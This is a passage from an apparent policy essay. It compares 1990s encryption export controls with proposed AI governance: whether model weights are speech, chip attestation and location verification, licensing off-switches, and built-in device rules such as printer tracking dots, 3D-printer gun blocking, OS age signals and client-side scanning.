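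The export rules had none of them. But that September the court withdrew its opinion so that more of its judges could rehear the case. The opinion therefore has no legal force, though, as an essayist in Lawfare observes, other courts have cited it widely. After the rules changed in 2000, the Commerce Department told Bernstein that he was allowed to post the code.

The ruling in *Junger v. Daley* still stands. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on a website for students. The Commerce Department said a textbook chapter containing such code needed no licence but the software did. In April 2000 another federal appeals court held that source code is protected speech, and sent the case back to a lower court to examine the new rules. The court said judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for controlling it. The government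 might then have to show that the harms are real and that the rule would reduce them.

But in a third case, a judge rejected the free-speech claim in 1996. Phil Karn had asked to export a disk of source code that officials already let people export in a printed book. He argued that foreigners could easily get the same code elsewhere, but the judge treated that as a foreign policy question for the president.

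### Are model weights speech?

If a government required a licence to publish an open-weight model, developers would probably cite *Bernstein* and *Junger*. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* sets out their likely argument that weights are like code and code is speech, so banning the release of weights is censorship. Its contributors disagreed about whether SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, was good policy, but agreed that this free-speech objection was weak. Another writer in Lawfare argues that language models are models of human expression and have a claim to count as pure speech, which would subject limits on them to the strictest test American courts apply.

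The comparison of model weights with source code looks doubtful. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, and Bernstein was trying to make a point about mathematics. Nobody writes the 22 billion weights in gpt-oss-20b, and nobody could learn much by reading them in order. They are more like object code, which only a computer reads. But researchers do study weights and share them to support scientific claims, so a judge could find some expression in publishing them.

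*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, October 2026) argues that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. This seems sensible, because a government that wrongly assumes weights are not speech could lose its whole system in court, perhaps just when it needs it. A durable licence might be modelled on the *Freedman* safeguards. The regulator would publish specific test criteria, such as how much a model helps a novice make a pathogen, instead of relying on "national security". It would have a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, to object. To block the release after that, it would have to persuade a judge and bear the burden of proof. The order against Fable and Mythos, a secret letter with no end date, had none of these features.

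*Junger* raises a harder problem. If judges ask whether a rule would really reduce the harm, it matters what people can already download. The government would have a decent case for delaying a model much more dangerous than anything public, but a poor one for blocking an American model when an equally capable Chinese model is on Hugging Face. Either way, this kind of licence requires very little surveillance, since the regulator tests a model and learns nothing about anyone who might use it.

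### From controlling the tool to reading the messages

Key escrow began a pattern in which governments that could not stop people from obtaining encryption asked for a way to read what those people encrypted. After the public argument ended, the NSA worked in secret. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 described BULLRUN, a programme that included inserting weaknesses into commercial encryption products. Jarvis and Martin think the agency may have invested more in covert methods because it had lost the debate over key escrow. The timing fits, but they have no direct evidence of the motive.

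By 2015 the head of the FBI and the British prime minister were publicly demanding "exceptional access", meaning that companies should build their services so that police with a warrant could read encrypted messages. *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) gave three reasons why this would be dangerous. Companies would have to abandon forward secrecy, the practice of deleting each key right after use so that a thief cannot unlock old messages. They would have to add complicated features to huge numbers of products, and complexity causes security flaws. And whoever held the access keys would become a target for every hostile intelligence service. If a British app must open its messages to British police, China can also ask for the same.

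Abelson and colleagues, some of whom had studied key escrow in 1997, asked governments to publish exact technical requirements that outsiders could test. They did not object to lawful surveillance itself. Governments have mostly kept pressing for access, and two disputes are ongoing.

Britain secretly ordered Apple to keep the ability to read users' iCloud backups. In February 2025, Apple withdrew its Advanced Data Protection feature, which leaves the keys on customers' own devices, from British users. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the government later narrowed its demand to UK users and that Apple went back to the tribunal that hears such cases. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 19 November the tribunal confirmed the order's existence, which ministers had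 refused to do for almost two years. In the first half of 2027, the tribunal will consider whether the order is lawful. Apple's withdrawal of the feature affected everyone in the country, while a house search affects one household. The government nevertheless argues that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home, car or parcels, and that the online world should be no different.

Canada's Senate is considering Bill C-22, on police access to data. The public safety minister has said that breaking encryption is off limits apart from a "minor opening" in extenuating circumstances. Geist (2026), in *Is Compromise on Encryption Possible?*, writes that neither side accepts this as a compromise. The police say the encryption provisions would barely change what they can already obtain, while nearly two dozen technology companies and industry groups say they would put every user at risk.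 The government says in its briefing notes that providers may refuse any requirement that would create a systemic weakness (*Senate committee review of Canada's Bill C-22*, 2026). Apple was not reassured, and told senators in November that it would not build a backdoor (Blake 2026, *Apple and Google Tell Senators*).

Governments could follow the same path with AI. If they tried to restrict open-weight models and failed, they might instead demand to see what people ask the models, perhaps through scanning software on users' devices. The history of encryption controls doesn't show that this must happen, but it is a good reason to consider, before adopting a control on a tool, what officials are likely to request if the control fails.

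### How far the comparison with AI holds

Strong encryption was cheap to produce. Zimmermann wrote the first version of PGP without a company or a large budget, and the mathematics was already public, so a Swiss or Israeli firm could easily make its own. Training a strong AI model costs far more. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported spending about $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its open-weight V3 model, excluding earlier experiments. Many companies can afford that, but a hobbyist cannot, and frontier models take many times more computing. Cost is the biggest difference between the two cases, and it makes controlling AI at the training stage more plausible, especially at the frontier.

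The export rules did not cover print, and PGP's source code was short enough for MIT Press to publish as a book in 1995. Volunteers abroad then scanned the pages back into computers. Printing the 12 gigabytes of gpt-oss-20b as plain text would take about 8 million pages, but printing is unnecessary because even a model ten times larger can be downloaded in hours on a good connection.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, people can copy them as they copied PGP, and the developer cannot recall them any more than customs officers could recall a program already on foreign computers. Khawam (2026) makes the same point in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* and concludes that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

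Encryption had no hardware chokepoint, because any home computer could run it. Small AI models are similar, since they run on gaming cards that millions of people own. Training a frontier model, however, takes a data centre full of specialised chips, which volunteers can't easily replace by pooling their computers. Volunteers could do this in the contest to break 56-bit keys because each computer tested its own batch of keys without communicating with the others, whereas machines training a model have to combine their results constantly. This barrier weakens every year as training methods improve, so the encryption controls of the 1990s may become a better guide to AI than they are today.

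Encryption also differs from AI in that it mainly protects its users, and hospitals, banks and power companies all need it. Criminals can use it to hide, but it does not help anyone pick a lock or grow a virus. The delay in the 1990s mostly left ordinary people less secure. AI can help attackers as well as clinics, so a delay is worth more for AI than it was for encryption, provided that defenders use the time to fix software or prepare for epidemics.

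Industry may resist limits on open-weight models in much the same way. In July 2026 Nvidia organised an open letter against them. OpenAI and Google signed within days, but Anthropic did not, although it says it opposes a ban (Masnick 2026, *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*). If Jarvis and Martin are right that commercial pressure ended key escrow, the letter matters more than any argument about free speech. But the industry is less united than it was over encryption. Microsoft and its allies all wanted to sell strong encryption abroad, while companies that earn their money from hosted models might lose little if nobody could publish weights.

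## Hardware attestation

Unlike the encryption controls of the 1990s, AI controls can work through chip factories and data centres, and engineers have proposed using the chips themselves to help enforce the rules. Most of these proposals build on attestation, in which a chip produces a signed statement about its identity, state or software that another party can check. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can already do this.

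### How attestation works

Attestation relies on digital signatures. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to confirm that a signature came from the private key, but nobody can use it to forge one. On a chip, the process goes roughly like this:

1. In the factory, the maker seals a different private key inside each chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
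2. When the chip starts up, it computes a fingerprint of the software it is loading, called a measurement. Changing one character of the software changes the whole measurement.
3. The verifier, meaning whoever wants to check the chip, sends it a random number.
4. The chip signs the measurement together with the random number and returns the result. Because the number is new each time, nobody can save a good report and send it again next month.
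5. The verifier checks the certificate and the signature, then compares the measurement with a policy, typically a list of approved software versions.
6. The chip passes or fails, and the people relying on the check decide what to do about it. A data-centre manager might replace a failed chip, while a customer might refuse to send it any data.

In the system that Nvidia sells to data centres, a program on the owner's server collects the signed report and forwards it to a verification service run by Nvidia. Nvidia also supplies the values to compare the report with, which it generates whenever it builds a new version of the chip's built-in software. The check runs daily or on demand.

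Passing attestation shows that a genuine chip loaded approved software. That check alone would have exposed the dummy servers in the Super Micro case, because a dummy has no key, and a key is harder to move to another machine than a label.

A passing attestation report doesn't show what anyone used the chip for. If two customers run the same language model on the same software, and one asks it to translate a recipe while the other asks for a phishing email, their reports will contain identical measurements. To tell the customers apart, the approved software would have to inspect their requests, which is the surveillance that most of these proposals are meant to avoid. A passing report also doesn't show that the approved software is free of bugs, and it gives no information about chips that nobody checked.

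### Locating a chip with a clock

Ordinary attestation does not show where a chip is, because a smuggled chip in Shenzhen can send its report over the internet. Timing the reply fixes this by limiting how far away the chip can be. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, found timing to be the most promising way to check a chip's location.

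Suppose a company says its chips are in Singapore. A trusted server in Singapore sends one of them a random number, and the signed reply arrives 4 milliseconds later. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the message and reply covered at most 1,200 kilometres in total and the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds, and about 26 in practice, because light travels about a third slower in optical fibre.

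The owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it look nearer. A slow reply proves very little, since a busy network could also cause it. Each millisecond that the chip spends computing its signature adds 150 kilometres to the possible distance. The trusted server also has to be close to the chip. If the nearest one to Singapore were in Tokyo, about 5,300 kilometres away, even the fastest possible reply from a chip in Singapore would be consistent with it being almost anywhere in eastern China.

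According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, estimate that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is too coarse to find a warehouse but usually good enough to tell whether a chip is in the right country. A chip's location also reveals much less than the phone records in the Midlothian robbery, because a data-centre chip normally stays in its rack.

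### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tool

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to keep exported AI chips in their licensed locations. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several acceptable methods, including regular audits at the customer's site, certificates from an American company that controls the chips, and "ping-based location verification" with a trusted server, so the Act would not necessarily require timing checks.

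The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether the timing method is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do it. The staff never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

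The bill cleared a House committee on 26 March, a week after prosecutors indicted Super Micro's co-founder (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In December the House added it to its final version of the annual defence bill. The Business Times reported on 9 December that Congress was on track to pass the package within days (*New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). A year earlier Nvidia, with White House support, had got a different chip bill removed from that year's defence bill.

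Nvidia announced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as optional software for monitoring a data centre's chips. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool to help stop smuggling. It gave no start date. The tool already monitors more than 100,000 chips, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

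The tool estimates location from communication delays and from other data that the server sends, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Because it is also a maintenance tool, it collects temperature, power use, errors and how busy each chip is. Nvidia has published the code of the program that runs on customers' servers, so they can check what it sends. But an export inspector needs only each chip's identity and location, and a cloud company might reasonably not want Nvidia to know when its chips are idle.

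### Proving which code ran

Verifiers can also ask for a measurement of the program a customer runs, if the program runs inside a protected part of the processor that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter. Heim and colleagues hoped this "confidential computing" would spare cloud companies from reading their customers' files. Some of the technology is on sale. Intel, for example, runs a service that checks Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips for use in confidential computing.

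Apple uses a similar method to keep users' data private even from Apple. When an AI request is too large for an iPhone to handle, the phone sends it only to servers that attest to running publicly listed software, which outside researchers can inspect. Any company offering a hosted model could do the same to show customers that it keeps no record of their conversations. Gladstein's dissident might find such a service a decent substitute for a weak model on her phone, if her government can't block it.

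Regulators might use the same technique to confirm that a company released the same model it tested. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, suggests that developers could prove their model had passed particular safety evaluations, and that data-centre operators could prove nobody had tampered with the work they host.

Proving how a company trained a model is harder, since a training run uses thousands of chips for months. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of using hardware to govern AI by how close they were to working. Billing records from cloud companies were already usable, but cryptographic proof of training was among the least mature. International treaties would depend heavily on this kind of proof.

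### Limiting links and issuing licences

Training a frontier model requires very fast connections between chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that encrypt the traffic between them and accept connections only from an approved group. If each group were limited to 64 chips, for example, a hospital could run a model on its own machines, but a smuggler with 10,000 chips could not easily combine them for one training run. The smuggler could still run finished models on 156 separate groups, so the limit would do little to prevent harmful uses of those models. It would also be less effective if researchers found better ways to train over slow connections. The mechanism remains a research proposal, with open questions about the many ways data centres wire their chips together.

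Licences that expire would give a government more control. James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes filling a chip with small circuits, each of which blocks an essential function unless the chip has a valid licence. The licence is an allowance of computing that runs down with use. When it gets low, the chip generates a random number, which the owner passes to the licensing authority. The authority signs a message adding, for instance, 2.6 × 10²¹ operations, about a month's work for an H100 at full speed. The chip checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and continues working, without needing a permanent connection.

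Ansari says each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100. But nobody has built a working prototype of on-chip metering for this purpose. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop it, and that it would take another 4 years to become widespread. If they started in early 2027, it would become widespread between mid-2032 and 2035. On the trend MIRI cites, a good gaming computer could by then exceed the limit in its treaty. The Plan A scenario has a similar timing problem, and Astral Codex Ten says that cruder off-switches might have to do until the cryptographic ones are ready.

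Surveillance would be limited, since the authority would learn roughly how much computing a company does but not what the computing is for. The loss of freedom could still be large. An authority that disliked a newspaper or a foreign government could refuse to renew its chip licences, and the chips would stop working when the licences expired.

### Proving less

Attestation can compromise its users' privacy, because a key that is unique to a chip works like a serial number. Websites that check the same computer can pool their records to track its owner. Engineers ran into this problem with the security chips in personal computers. In 2004 the cryptographers Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen published a solution called direct anonymous attestation, which then became part of the standard for those chips.

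Hardware attestation can use a kind of group signature. Every chip in a group has its own private key, but the same public key verifies all their signatures, so the verifier learns that some genuine chip signed the report without learning which. If a thief publishes a chip's private key, verifiers can put it on a list and reject signatures made with it.

Complete anonymity would defeat a location check, because a company that had smuggled out 9,999 of its 10,000 chips could answer 10,000 times with the remaining one. The 2004 scheme can prevent this by having each chip use a different pseudonym with each verifier, but always the same one with a given verifier. A company could then show that 10,000 different chips are in Singapore without disclosing any serial numbers.

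Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Suppose a company wants to prove that a training run stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP without giving the total to a regulator who might leak it. Each chip locks its own count in the mathematical equivalent of a sealed envelope and signs the envelope. With the right kind of envelope, anyone can combine thousands of them into one that contains the sum, without opening any. The company then proves to the regulator that the sum is below 10²⁵ without revealing anything else.

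The arithmetic in that example is simple enough that proving it is practical. Proving in the same way that a company carried out every step of a large training run correctly would take far more computing than the training itself. The proof also covers only the chips whose envelopes went into it, so a regulator would still need to know, probably from sales records, whether the company had left any out.

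A less intrusive approach is to run the checking program inside the protected part of the processor and let out only an agreed answer, such as "this model passed this test". Both sides can read the program beforehand. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a separate processor for such jobs, which would sit in a sealed case with the AI chip and see everything going in and out of the chip. A software update could make this processor report much more than the agreed answers, so the owner needs a way to refuse new questions. O'Gara and colleagues warn that careless designs could help governments increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activity.

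### How checks for owners became checks on owners

Personal computers provide a precedent. In 1999 Compaq, HP, IBM, Intel and Microsoft formed an alliance to develop "trusted computing". It led to the Trusted Platform Module, a small chip that measures the software a computer loads as it starts. Its best-known use protects the owner. Windows can store the key to an encrypted disk in the module. The module releases the key only if the startup software is unchanged, so a thief can't unlock a stolen laptop's disk by tampering with that software.

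But the same measurement can also go to someone else, who can then refuse to deal with a computer whose owner has changed something. When Microsoft announced a more ambitious system called Palladium in 2002, critics such as the security researcher Ross Anderson predicted that film studios and software companies would use it to control what people did with their own machines. In 2003, Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation proposed a compromise called owner override, which would let owners make their computers report whatever software they chose, so nobody could use the reports against them. The industry did not adopt it, since a report that the owner can falsify is useless to a film studio. Microsoft later dropped most of Palladium.

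Much of what the critics feared has happened piecemeal. The studios' copy protection required a security feature in Intel's processors to play ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on a computer. Intel left the feature out of its newer desktop chips from 2021, so people who upgraded could no longer use approved software to play discs they had bought. Many video games use the Trusted Platform Module to catch cheaters, as the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) points out. Some banking apps won't run on a phone whose owner has replaced the maker's version of Android, even if the replacement is more secure.

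Players who hate cheats generally like the check on games, and banks have good reasons to worry about tampered phones, but both checks made owners use a device that someone else had approved or go without. Similarly, Nvidia described Fleet Intelligence in 2025 as an "optional service" that would help customers look after their chips, but within a year it was telling some of them that they had to use it.

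### Data centres and home computers

Enforcing rules this way is easiest in data centres. Their AI chips mostly belong to companies, and O'Gara and colleagues cite a figure that puts these chips at less than 1 in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2023. The draft Chip Security Act leaves out consumer hardware and edge devices (computers outside data centres, such as those in cars and cameras), according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

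Attestation could technically work at home as well, because most recent computers and phones have the necessary hardware. But enforcing a ban on a particular open-weight model would take much more than that hardware. A list of banned models would miss altered copies, as it would on Hugging Face, so the computer would have to run only approved models. Because a model is a file that a program reads, the computer would also have to run only approved programs. People who write software would then need approval to run their own programs. A locked device need not report to anyone, but if officials wanted proof that the lock was still in place, it would have to send reports, and each would concern a household instead of a company.

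The two kinds of chip are also less distinct than the bill makes them look. O'Gara and colleagues mention customers who bought gaming cards in bulk and linked them to train AI, in breach of Nvidia's terms. They suggest that chip makers might want hardware checks to enforce such terms, which would bring the checks into products people buy for their homes.

### Is it a backdoor?

The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that policing AI on the chip amounts to a mandated vulnerability, or backdoor. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* makes a fuller version of the argument. Any built-in control gives hackers a single target, and the Clipper chip showed how badly a built-in government control can go wrong. Nvidia compares an off-switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It adds that its chips are in CT scanners and air-traffic radar. (Nvidia also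 earns more when governments put fewer conditions on its sales.)

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* points out that the same chips go to American and allied customers, so an enemy who hacked the location feature might learn where sensitive government computers are. Foreign customers worry too. In 2025 China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote shutdown features in its H20 chips (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Such suspicion could help Huawei sell its own chips.

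Supporters of the bill reply that it requires nothing of the sort. *The Chip Security Act*, by the campaign group CAIS Action Fund, quotes text ruling out any requirement for a kill switch. But the Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that the bill would have officials study whether to add further mechanisms, including ones that check what a chip is doing or shut it down. Ball's worry therefore applies less to this bill than to a later law that might follow the study.

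The argument against a backdoor is much stronger for some designs than for others. A Clipper key would have opened people's conversations. A location key signs replies to a random number, so someone who stole it could lie about where one chip is but could not read the chip's data or turn it off. Nvidia already sells chips with keys like this and recommends using them. Clipper is therefore a poor comparison for this kind of check, though the program that collects the reports gives attackers another target on every server.

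The objection is strong against expiring licences. If the licensing authority lost its signing key, came under cyberattack or fell out with a customer's government, working chips would stop. Longer licences would give hospitals more time to cope, but would also let thieves use stolen chips for longer. Exempting small installations would help more, since a CT scanner can't be used to train a frontier model.

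### Old chips, silent chips and opened chips

None of this applies to most chips already in use. Fleet Intelligence can attest only Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The older H100 can be attested through other services, such as Intel's, but this requires the owner's cooperation, which a smuggler won't give.

Supporters can reply that old chips will soon matter less, since chips made before 2027 would be an eighth of the world's AI computing by 2030 if the total doubled every year. This is a good reply if the rule is about the largest training runs, but a poor one if it is about a fixed level of danger, because better training methods would by 2030 let the same old chips train about 27 times as many models of a given ability, on the trend used by the MIRI treaty.

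Some owners will not install updates or respond to attestation requests. A verifier can fail a chip that runs outdated software and treat a missing response as a reason to inspect the site. Inspection works when a company has declared 10,000 chips in one building, where an inspector can count them. It would not work for gaming cards, because millions of them are switched off at any moment. Some military and research sites deliberately keep their machines offline, so the bill's option of an on-site audit makes more sense for them.

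Physical tampering is harder to defend against, because the person holding a smuggled chip has the strongest motive to break it open. In October 2025 academic researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel server processors, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Chip makers often exclude attacks that require physical access from their security guarantees, but those are the attacks that matter for export controls. O'Gara and colleagues want protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including governments.

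Ansari argues for a lower standard, modelled on international nuclear inspections, which use seals that can be broken but not without leaving a trace. For AI chips this would mean occasional visits to data centres to look for damage. Giving each chip its own key also limits the harm from a stolen key. Someone hiding 600 chips would have to extract 600 keys, and a verifier would notice the same key being used in two places. This is partly why anonymous signatures need the pseudonyms described above. Without them, someone could use a single stolen key for any number of chips.

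### Who holds the keys

Nvidia currently certifies its chips' keys, decides which software counts as genuine and runs the service that checks the software against that standard. Customers, and any government that relies on the results, have to trust Nvidia. The American government could also pressure the company. It got two of Anthropic's models switched off worldwide with one letter, and a letter to Nvidia could in principle make a foreign company's chips fail their checks.

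Independent verifiers would reduce the risk, as Intel's service already does to some extent. Ansari also mentions open-source designs for the circuits that hold the keys, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which outsiders can examine for hidden features. Neither measure would help a customer whose licence required a signature from one particular government.

Requiring several signatures can spread that power, but the effect depends on how many are required. If chips run only when both the United States and China have signed, as a treaty like Plan A might need, either can stop everyone's chips. If any one of five countries can sign, the chips are safe from political shutdowns, but a single careless or corrupt signer can license anybody. If three of the five must sign, stopping a chip also takes three refusals.

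## Rules built into devices and models

Attestation lets an outsider check what a machine is running. A built-in rule is meant to make that check unnecessary by preventing the product from performing the forbidden act. If the maker of a robot vacuum cleaner leaves out face recognition, the machine can't identify visitors, and nobody has to watch its owner.

Built-in rules differ in what leaves the device when somebody asks for something forbidden:

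- A refusing product stops and sends nothing to anyone.
- A marking product does the job but leaves a trace in the output, which somebody can read later.
- A reporting product sends information about the user to someone else.

A manufacturer can combine these designs or switch between them later. A printer that now only refuses prohibited jobs needs little more than an internet connection and a software update to start reporting them.

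### Copiers that refuse banknotes

In the 1990s, cheap colour copiers and scanners made counterfeiting possible for amateurs, and central banks persuaded manufacturers to build in a check for banknotes. Many banknotes carry a pattern of small rings, which the computer scientist Markus Kuhn noticed in 2002 after a colour copier would not copy the notes. A group of central banks also supplies detection software, which Adobe built into its image editor Photoshop.

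The check runs inside the product and collects no data, so a false alarm only takes a little of the user's time. Nobody knows how many forgeries it has prevented. It didn't end desktop counterfeiting. According to the US Secret Service, inkjet and laser printers produced nearly 60% of the fake dollars it recovered in the US in 2013, up from under 1% in 1995. Printers improved greatly over those years, so the share might have been even higher without the check. Shops and banks also inspect notes, so forgers who got past the check could still be caught when they spent them.

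Designers complained because American law allows a colour picture of a banknote if it is one-sided and much larger or smaller than the real thing, but Photoshop could not distinguish advertising designers from forgers and blocked both. The free editor GIMP has no such check, and users could delete one if it were added, because anyone may change the source code.

### Dots on every page

Many colour laser printers add a grid of tiny, nearly invisible yellow dots to each page. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) decoded the dots from one Xerox model and found that they encoded the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing. Manufacturers had added the dots to help governments trace forgeries, and for years few owners knew about them.

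The dots stay on the paper, and investigators need sales records or the printer itself to connect a serial number with a person. They normally trace a page only after it has raised suspicion. But the printer marks everybody's pages, including anonymous leaflets, and the marks last as long as the paper.

Dutch police reportedly used printer tracking dots in 2004 to pursue a gang forging train tickets. The dots' role in the best-known case is less clear. In 2017 The Intercept published a scan of a leaked NSA report, and the dots showed when someone had printed it. Reality Winner, a contractor, went to prison for the leak. But NSA logs showed that only six people had printed the report, and Winner had emailed The Intercept from a work computer, so investigators may not have needed the dots. The European Commission said in 2008 that such tracking could violate the right to privacy. In 2018 researchers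 in Dresden published software that masks the dots.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer image, audio and text generators to mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable form. A mark meaning only "AI made this" reveals nothing about the user. If the mark also carried an account number, it would work like a printer's tracking dots on everything a person made. Neither kind of mark would be reliable with open-weight models, since users can leave it out.

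### 3D printers and gun parts

Police are finding more guns without serial numbers. Lieb (2026), in *‘It’s not going to work’*, reports that federal authorities received nearly 27,500 privately made guns linked to crimes in 2023, up from about 1,600 six years earlier, though the figures don't show how many came from 3D printers. In May 2026 New York became the first state to require 3D printers to block the printing of guns.

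The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) requires printers to check every design file before they start and refuse any that would produce a gun or an illegal gun part. The rule also covers machines that carve objects out of a solid block. A working group has a year to recommend standards, and if it finds the technology infeasible, the requirement is postponed. The state may also build a library of gun blueprints, including scans of seized weapons, for companies that develop the detectors, and that library could attract thieves.

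California's governor signed a similar law on 26 September 2026, but it depends on a standard from ASTM International, a private standards body. According to the enrolled text in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), the state's Department of Justice must check every quarter, starting by July 2027, whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology. If ASTM publishes one that shows blocking is feasible, the department has two years to write its rules, and a ban on selling printers that fail them starts a year later. A standard published in mid-2027 could lead to a ban as late as mid-2030. If there is no standard by July 2029, the department may stop checking.

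Engineers disagree about whether blocking can work. A manager at Physna, which sells software for comparing shapes, told Lieb that the technology was ready. The head of the Association of 3D Printing supports both states' efforts but expects criminals to alter their designs or print elsewhere. Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, is certain that ASTM will never publish a standard, because many gun parts are shaped like harmless objects, and concludes that the law will do nothing. That seems too confident, because a detector could probably recognise unaltered copies of well-known designs, which would stop some teenagers but very few gunsmiths.

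Everytown for Gun Safety, which sponsored the California bill, is partly concerned about teenagers and cites an 18-year-old in San Jose whose bedroom held two 3D printers and 27 finished or nearly finished guns. The National Rifle Association says such laws restrict only people who obey them. EFF objected to an earlier version of the bill because it would subject every print to surveillance, block lawful objects and exempt film studios but not amateur costume makers. That version also made it a crime for owners to disable the block, according to Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill*. Legislators dropped that offence, so the final law puts its main duty on sellers and gives police no new reason to examine anyone's printer.

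The harm done by mistakes depends on the design. Lieb quotes an estimate of more than 3 million 3D printers worldwide. If each ran 100 jobs a year and a detector wrongly rejected one harmless job in a thousand, there would be about 300,000 wrong rejections a year, which would annoy many hobbyists. If the printers also reported each rejection, the police would receive 300,000 groundless tips. Neither state's definition of blocking technology includes reporting, but neither specifies whether the check runs inside the printer or on a company's server, where somebody could keep a copy of every design.

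### An age signal from the operating system

California's next built-in rule does send out information about the user. From 1 January 2027, whoever sets up a phone or computer will have to enter the main user's age or birth date. The operating system will then give any app that user downloads one of four age ranges: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. The app's developer must treat that range as knowledge of the user's age and follow the laws that protect children. GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) gives the text as amended in September 2026, which defines an app broadly enough to include a chatbot. The start date still stood in late November, according to Alajaji's *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect* (2026).

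This is a reporting design, but each report has only four possible answers, or two bits of information. The law also forbids companies to share the signal for other purposes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856* (2026) compares this design with the alternatives. Asking for a birth date on every site verifies nothing. Checking identity documents would spread copies of them across dozens of companies. Estimating age from faces or behaviour requires a great deal of data and works worst near the ages that matter.

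The signal doesn't verify a user's age either, so a 14-year-old who sets up a laptop alone can claim to be 40. But a parent can enter a child's age once for the whole device, and developers can no longer claim not to know a user's age.

EFF (2026) expects the law to become more intrusive than it looks, because it thinks penalties of up to $7,500 per affected child will push companies to demand identity documents or face scans. Companies that make a good-faith effort are not liable for a wrong signal, so the pressure may be weaker than EFF fears. But legislators can also require more, as Texas does by making app stores verify ages and get parents' consent. In July 2026 the Supreme Court declined to block the Texas law while opponents challenge it, as ABC13 Houston's *Supreme Court won't block Texas from enforcing a law requiring age verification* (2026) reports.

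Open-source operating systems such as Linux caused a different problem because volunteers maintain many of them, often without central user accounts, so nobody is in a position to run an age system, as Slater (2026) explains in *Supporting Openness & Safety*. California and Colorado exempted software that anyone may copy, modify and redistribute. Illinois did not, according to Rudra (2026) in *Illinois Just Told Every Operating System to Start Reporting Your Kid's Age*. Its law gives device makers until January 2028 to comply and apps until July 2028. Under the exemption, a child's Linux computer may send no age signal. Accepting this gap is sensible, because few children will go to the trouble of installing Linux and closing the gap would mean regulating what software people may install.

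### Scanning on the user's own device

Companies have long compared photos on their servers with digital fingerprints of known child-abuse images. They can't do this when customers use end-to-end encryption, because only the customers hold the keys. Client-side scanning makes the comparison on the customer's device, before the photo is encrypted. Its supporters see it as a compromise in which everyone gets encryption and the company learns only about matches. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior technical officials in British intelligence, argued in 2022 that such scanning could be done safely in many situations.

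In August 2021, Apple announced a system under which iPhones would compare photos bound for iCloud storage with digital fingerprints of known child-abuse images, supplied by child-protection organisations. After about 30 matches, Apple staff would look at the images and report the account. Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at one in a trillion per year. Within two weeks, outside researchers had produced two different images with the same fingerprint. Apple postponed the plan that September and abandoned it in December 2022.

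In October 2021, fourteen security researchers published *Bugs in Our Pockets*, the best-known critique. Several of them had also written the 2015 paper against exceptional access to encrypted messages. Their main objections were:

- Nothing in the technology limits it to child abuse. The owner of the phone can't read the list of fingerprints, so a government could have a protest poster added without anyone noticing.
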